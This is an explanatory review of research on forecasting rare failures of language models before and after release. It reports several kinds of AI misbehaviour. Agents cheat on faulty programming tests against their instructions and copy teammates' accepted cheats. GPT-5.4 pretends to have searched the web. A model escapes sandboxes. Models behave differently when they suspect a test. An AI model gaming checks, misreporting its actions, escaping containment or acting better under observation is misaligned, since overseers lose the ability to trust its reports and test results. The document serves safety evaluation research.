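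| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but could still forecast that a million queries will include one that fails in about 6.5% of runs.

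The main experiments used queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 queries per substance. Sampling every query thousands of times would have taken too much computation, so the researchers mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one failure. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

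| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (tests of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single request is very risky, as in the earlier example of 10,000 requests that each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing.

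Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Overestimating is the better bias, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

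The average error was much smaller, at 0.17, in a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query. This figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the lowest rate that so few samples can detect is between 0.2% and 1%, which left only two or three orders of magnitude in which forecasts and outcomes could differ.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts, but they used probabilities estimated by importance sampling instead of the chance of one fixed sentence. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewrites to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the larger group also had rewrites in the smaller one. The test therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it works for new requests.

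### When the forecast is too low

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and checked deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The behaviour to forecast was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

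They trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the tail keeps following a straight line beyond the test data, which isn't true of every distribution. The other is that the test contains every kind of prompt that will matter later. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to an unusually risky kind, a test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, but a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 100. When the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and a better method of fitting it won't help if those prompts hold no information about the risky kind.

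Their analysis also helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The usual rule for estimating the rarity of each top score makes the fitted line too steep on average, which raises the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small group and a large one, use the small group to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. To keep the model from becoming more dangerous, they block training signals that would raise a prompt's risk score. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely.

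On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The training prompts must include the risky kinds, so the method can't prepare a model for a kind of prompt nobody has thought of.

### Reaching one in a billion

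Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful responses to build their altered model, but these are hard to obtain when the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead train the altered model on a signal that tends to accompany the behaviour. For example, if the behaviour is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, the signal could be the probability of the delete command.

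They tested this on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly with a simple event, the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The true probability of this event is easy to calculate by adding up the probabilities that the model gives the chosen token at each step until it first appears, then averaging the totals over many runs. There is no comparable shortcut for calculating the probability of a harmful answer.

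Underestimates can lead auditors to miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms or send them to the wrong place. Yang and colleagues measure both kinds of error in orders of magnitude. The usual alternative is to divide each error by the true value, square the result and average over all estimates, but this penalises overestimates far more than underestimates. An estimate 100 times too high counts as 9,801, while one 100 times too low counts as less than 1. A few extreme overestimates can therefore dominate the average, and a limited number of repeats may miss them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules designed for very small probabilities.

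For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value, averaged across events. For events between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method used less than 1/800 of the compute of ordinary sampling, including the compute for training the altered model. When the event required three different tokens in any order, the saving was at most elevenfold, and ordinary sampling used less compute for the more common events of this type. A real failure can usually happen in many more ways than three tokens can be ordered, so savings of several hundredfold may not carry over.

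Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model, not an altered one. Their method pauses the model partway through its responses, copies those that seem likely to lead to the behaviour and drops some of the others. Suppose that 2 of 100 partial responses look risky. Each response starts with a weight of 0.01. The method continues with 50 copies made from the two risky responses, which share a weight of 0.02, and 50 responses drawn from the other 98, which share 0.98. If ten of the risky copies and none of the others end in a harmful answer, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 10 × 0.02/50, or 0.4%.

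They compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples for each estimate:

| Type of request | 10,000 ordinary runs | Liu and colleagues | Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

This isn't a fair test of importance sampling. The altered model gave harmful answers to the disinformation requests in 2.3% of samples and to the hate requests in 1.9%, less often than the original model did. Rates of 2% to 4% are also common enough to measure directly. With 1,024 ordinary runs, the standard error for disinformation would be about 0.5 percentage points, the same as the spread of Liu and colleagues' estimates. Their spread was clearly smaller only for illegal goods, at 0.07 points compared with a standard error of 0.16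 from ordinary runs.

Their method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In a test with a small story-writing model, they widened the definition of a toxic story after collecting the samples. Most versions of their method estimated the new probability to within about 2%, while the importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low because the altered model was geared to the old definition.

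The methods of Yang and Liu estimate how likely rare outputs are for a fixed prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of prompts trigger a rare behaviour, using only the model's responses. The software generates prompts from random numbers, so every prompt has a definite probability. It then approaches the rare behaviour in stages. To estimate the chance of an extremely long response, for example, it could draw 100 prompts, keep the ten that produced the longest responses, and vary those until it had 100 prompts with responses at least as long as the shortest of the ten. Each round reaches prompts that are ten times rarer. If 30 of the 100 prompts produce responses over the target length after three rounds, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

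Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 responses for an estimate. But people don't write prompts made of random tokens, and the researchers say their figures provide a controlled way to compare models, not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### A catalogue of strange behaviour

All these methods require someone to name the behaviour first. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) searched much more widely, using automated tools to search six open-weight models for single prompts that cause surprising or harmful behaviour. It published over 175,000 transcripts, grouped into more than 1,300 patterns that range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm.

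In one of the harmless cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received an English exercise about whether to throw one person out of an overcrowded lifeboat to save the rest, and it answered in Russian. The prompt didn't mention Russia or ask for another language, and the researchers don't know why it happened. This is a real case similar to the invented soup recipe that always comes back in Polish.

The search uses two methods. One gradually changes prompts to bring them closer to producing a chosen behaviour, using information from inside the model. The other generates and tests a large number of prompts. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, then answers a list of yes-or-no questions to decide whether each response shows the behaviour. Automated searches tend to exploit any gap in such a list. An early version counted advice to put ice on one's skin as encouraging self-harm, so people reviewed the transcripts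 and an AI agent revised the questions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels. Gemma is also one of the six models being tested, and it could be less reliable when judging its own responses.

Chowdhury and colleagues ran the prompts many more times to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appear in 1% of responses and others appear consistently. A developer who ran a prompt 20 times would have an 82% chance of missing a 1% behaviour. A consistent behaviour would appear on the first run, so the difficulty is finding the prompt that produces it.

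### How many bad inputs, and which ones?

The rates in WeirdChat are shares of responses to a given prompt, not shares of conversations. A behaviour that follows a rare prompt every time may be less of a problem than one that follows a common prompt 1% of the time. Working out which affects more people also requires a sample of real traffic, because it depends on how often users type each prompt.

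A developer may learn from a forecast that about one query in 100,000 will produce dangerous instructions more than half the time, without learning which query it is or what to fix. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes estimating the probability of rare events from exploring what they look like. Eshra and colleagues point out that a search for failures deliberately favours prompts that cause them, so the share of such prompts it finds does not show how common they are elsewhere. Jones and colleagues note that a search can also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and miss others because it covered the wrong inputs.

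Correcting a model's responses to the bad prompts found by a search doesn't lower the overall risk by a known amount. If a developer retrains a model on 50 bad prompts and it then handles all 50 correctly, it may have learned a general lesson or only those 50 cases. To find out which, the developer needs a new estimate from prompts that weren't used in the search.

Comparing two independent searches could give a rough idea of how much remains to be found. Suppose one search finds 200 patterns, another finds 150, and 100 appear in both. The larger search found two thirds of the smaller one's patterns, so its 200 may be about two thirds of all patterns. That would make 300 in total, including 50 that neither search found. The true total is probably higher, because both searches are likely to find the same easy cases.

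## Why predictions made before release can fail in use

A predictor that does well on a developer's test prompts may do badly on the prompts that users send later. Any difference between these two sets of inputs is called distribution shift, and it can be caused by new users, a new feature, a news event or an attacker looking for weak spots. Predictions can also fail after a developer updates the model or rewrites its standing instructions, because the model may then respond differently to a familiar prompt.

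### Confidence without data

Most predictors give a forecast for any input, including one unlike anything in their training data. Suppose a developer fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results on prompts of 10 to 200 words, and finds that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 3 minus 0.01 for each word. The curve gives a success rate of 95% at 10 words and 73% at 200, which matches the data. At 2,000 words it gives about one in 24 million. The developer has no results for prompts near that length to support this figure, and such a prompt may even be easy, perhaps because the user has pasted in a document that contains the answer.

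More flexible predictors have the same problem, because two of them can make the same predictions on every test prompt and different ones on all other prompts. If none of the test prompts names a Polish dish, a predictor may learn that the chatbot always answers English prompts in English. It will then assign near-certain probability to the wrong answer language for the soup recipe. Good calibration on the test prompts doesn't prevent this, and neither do conformal guarantees, which assume that new prompts come from the same source as the old ones.

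An obvious remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs and make no forecast for them.

### Can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied detectors that learn only from familiar inputs and must then flag unfamiliar ones in a mixture of both. They call the task learnable if a single training procedure can, with enough data, get arbitrarily close to the best detector in a given class for every permitted distribution of inputs.

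No non-trivial class of detectors can learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if every distribution of inputs is permitted. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either. Suppose the prompt "Continue" makes up 1% of familiar traffic and 2% of unfamiliar traffic. If a tenth of all traffic is unfamiliar, a given "Continue" is probably familiar (0.9% of all traffic against 0.2%). If nine tenths of traffic is unfamiliar, the same prompt is probably unfamiliar (1.8% against 0.1%). The training data look the same in both cases, so the detector has to classify the prompt the same way in both and will be wrong in one.

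Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for distributions that don't overlap. It assumes that, for each input, some detector in the class would flag it, and that the number of inputs a detector can accept has no limit. It also assumes that the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. (Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of two, since no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one.) Neural networks generally meet these conditions when the set of possible inputs is infinite.

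This theorem doesn't strictly apply to prompts of limited length, because there are finitely many of them. But a version for detectors scored by AUROC, which makes a similar assumption about the class, requires only that the possible inputs greatly outnumber the VC dimension. Even 20-token prompts should be numerous enough.

These theorems rule out a universal detector but still allow one that works well on particular data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even if the amount of data required may depend on the distribution. They show that a known minimum distance between the two does guarantee this weaker form of learnability. The detector accepts an input if it lies within that distance of a training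 example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input because, by assumption, none lies that close. Its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the familiar region.

To apply this result to prompts, a developer would need a measure of distance that separates the two kinds, and there is no agreed measure of closeness in meaning. A model's behaviour on an unfamiliar input is also not necessarily hard to predict. A model may reliably solve a sum that nobody has typed before, and its response to the locked-door prompt would still be as unpredictable as a coin toss even if that prompt were the most common one in the data.

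### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) aims instead to make few errors on new inputs of any kind by abstaining on some of them. The predictor gets n labelled training examples and n unlabelled examples of the new inputs. The true labelling rule must be the same for both sets and belong to a known class with VC dimension d.

The Rejectron algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data. It then searches the same class for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. The true rule is one of the candidates, so if the first classifier were still making many errors on the new inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there and the search would continue.

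With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm gives wrong answers on at most 2ε of the new inputs and abstains on at most ε of inputs like the old ones, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

A linear predictor with nine features has a VC dimension of 10. With 100,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the limits are about 20% for errors and 10% for abstentions. With ten million examples of each kind, they fall to 2.3% and 1.2%.

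The guarantee doesn't limit abstentions on the new inputs, so the algorithm may abstain on all of them if they have nothing in common with the old ones. The guarantee also requires a batch of the new inputs, which a developer doesn't have before release. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest uses such as a daily check of recent traffic. Without the batch, an attacker who found a single error could keep repeating it.

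Two of the assumptions are doubtful when the label is a language model's behaviour. An update to the model changes the rule, and a prompt that the model refuses half the time has no fixed label. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below √η. If η is 1%, this limit is about 10%, up to a constant factor.

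Computing time is another obstacle. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a faster alternative that accepts or rejects a whole batch of new inputs, but it can reject a batch after a tiny shift. Its speed depends on assumptions about the training data. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that without such assumptions, rejecting batches is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. There is strong reason to think that both are then infeasible, even for linear classifiers.

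They also found an efficient method for linear classifiers when the learner can choose inputs and get their labels before it sees the new inputs. Developers can do something similar by running their own model on any prompt. But a linear rule is unlikely to describe when a chatbot refuses.

### Simulating a release

How much these limits matter depends on how far real traffic shifts from one release to the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast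 for the new model. After release, the same grader checked the model's real replies.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared their simulation's forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the test's six misses were ties on extremism, where it had found no failures in either model. Nobody can tell beforehand which rates will change this much. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the test in 16.

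Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. Some behaviours are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For the 27 cases of disallowed content, whose rates the paper lists, the correlation works out at about 0.89 for the simulation and about 0.83 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rate.

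For GPT-5.4, the release with the strictest test, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each behaviour would keep its previous rate (p = 0.66). It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

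The team also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The first set had no statistically significant advantage over Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The final analysis showed a significant advantage (p = 0.047), but it includes corrections that the team made after seeing the outcomes.

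Deployment simulation forecasts how often a behaviour will occur across many conversations, not how the model will respond to a particular input. It generates one new reply per conversation, so a good reply doesn't show that the model would behave well on a second run. It can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Extreme-value forecasts can estimate the risk of rarer failures, but like deployment simulation, they assume that later queries will resemble the tested ones.

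Some failures become visible only after the reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user whose ambiguous request led ChatGPT to write a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear when the user ran the macro and complained. Sheahan had models search real conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, and found that conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's model specification.

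### Changed inputs or unrealistic conditions

A simulated forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model will work. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on those from GPT-5.2's:

| Rates compared | Source of any difference |
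|---|---|
| Simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations and to GPT-5.4's | Changed inputs |
| Simulated and real replies to GPT-5.4's conversations | Unrealistic conditions |
| Simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations and real replies to GPT-5.4's | Both |

The errors multiply and can cancel out. If changed inputs halve the forecast and unrealistic conditions double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

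If conditions had been perfectly realistic, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Unrealistic conditions must therefore account for at least a factor of eight of the error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed this problem.

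The small effect of changed inputs is reassuring only for successive versions of the same product. Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on the public WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with these older conversations, compared with 1.75 with recent ones. In 64% of comparisons, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. A new product or a new tool could change the inputs much more than two years of ordinary use did.

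Realistic conditions are hardest to create for agents, because their tools depend on files and servers that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. The researchers therefore had a language model imitate the tools' responses, and tested it with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

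### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves in use. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs but only 5% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 1.9% of test runs and about 9.6% of real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 1.9% more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 9.6%.

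*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was less prone than its predecessors to breaking out of a restricted environment in controlled tests. But its output also included suspicions that it was being tested more often than the output of other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model may have done better in the tests because it is safer, because it more often suspected it was being tested, or both.

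Real conversations give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test than conventional tests do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. While it was working, its reasoning mentioned a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. On both measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

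Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss cases where it recognises a test but doesn't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of runs, but recognised 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.5 were 11.0% and 12.5%. Probes often fail on new data and have not yet proved reliable at detecting recognition that a model doesn't mention.

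A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Some experiments that added remarks about testing to a model's reasoning, or removed them, also found little effect on its answers, but others found that this changed how often models acted covertly. The effect therefore needs to be measured for each model and behaviour.

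### The rest of the input

Besides the user's request, an agent reads the developer's instructions, the results of its tools, the history of the task and, increasingly, the work of other agents. Any of these can change the agent's behaviour even when the request stays the same.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents running GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

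The effect varied between models. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheats in view probably comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid added this sentence to the instructions of agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A developer who tested the agents without that sentence would have had little warning that they would cheat so often with it.

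Someone who can see the record can predict these agents fairly well. Suppose half of them see an accepted cheat and half see only honest work. A predictor given only the programming problem can do no better than forecast 49% for every agent, with an average squared penalty of 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. A predictor also given the record can forecast 94% for one half and 4% for the other, which lowers the penalty to about 0.05.

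Before release, however, the record doesn't exist yet, because the agents write it as they work. One agent's output becomes another's input, so a small change in behaviour can shift the inputs for the whole group. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

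Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when the record had not marked the cheat as accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, and the number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings.

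Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The 94% figure is therefore a good forecast for similar agents that can already see an accepted cheat, but it doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use will come across one.
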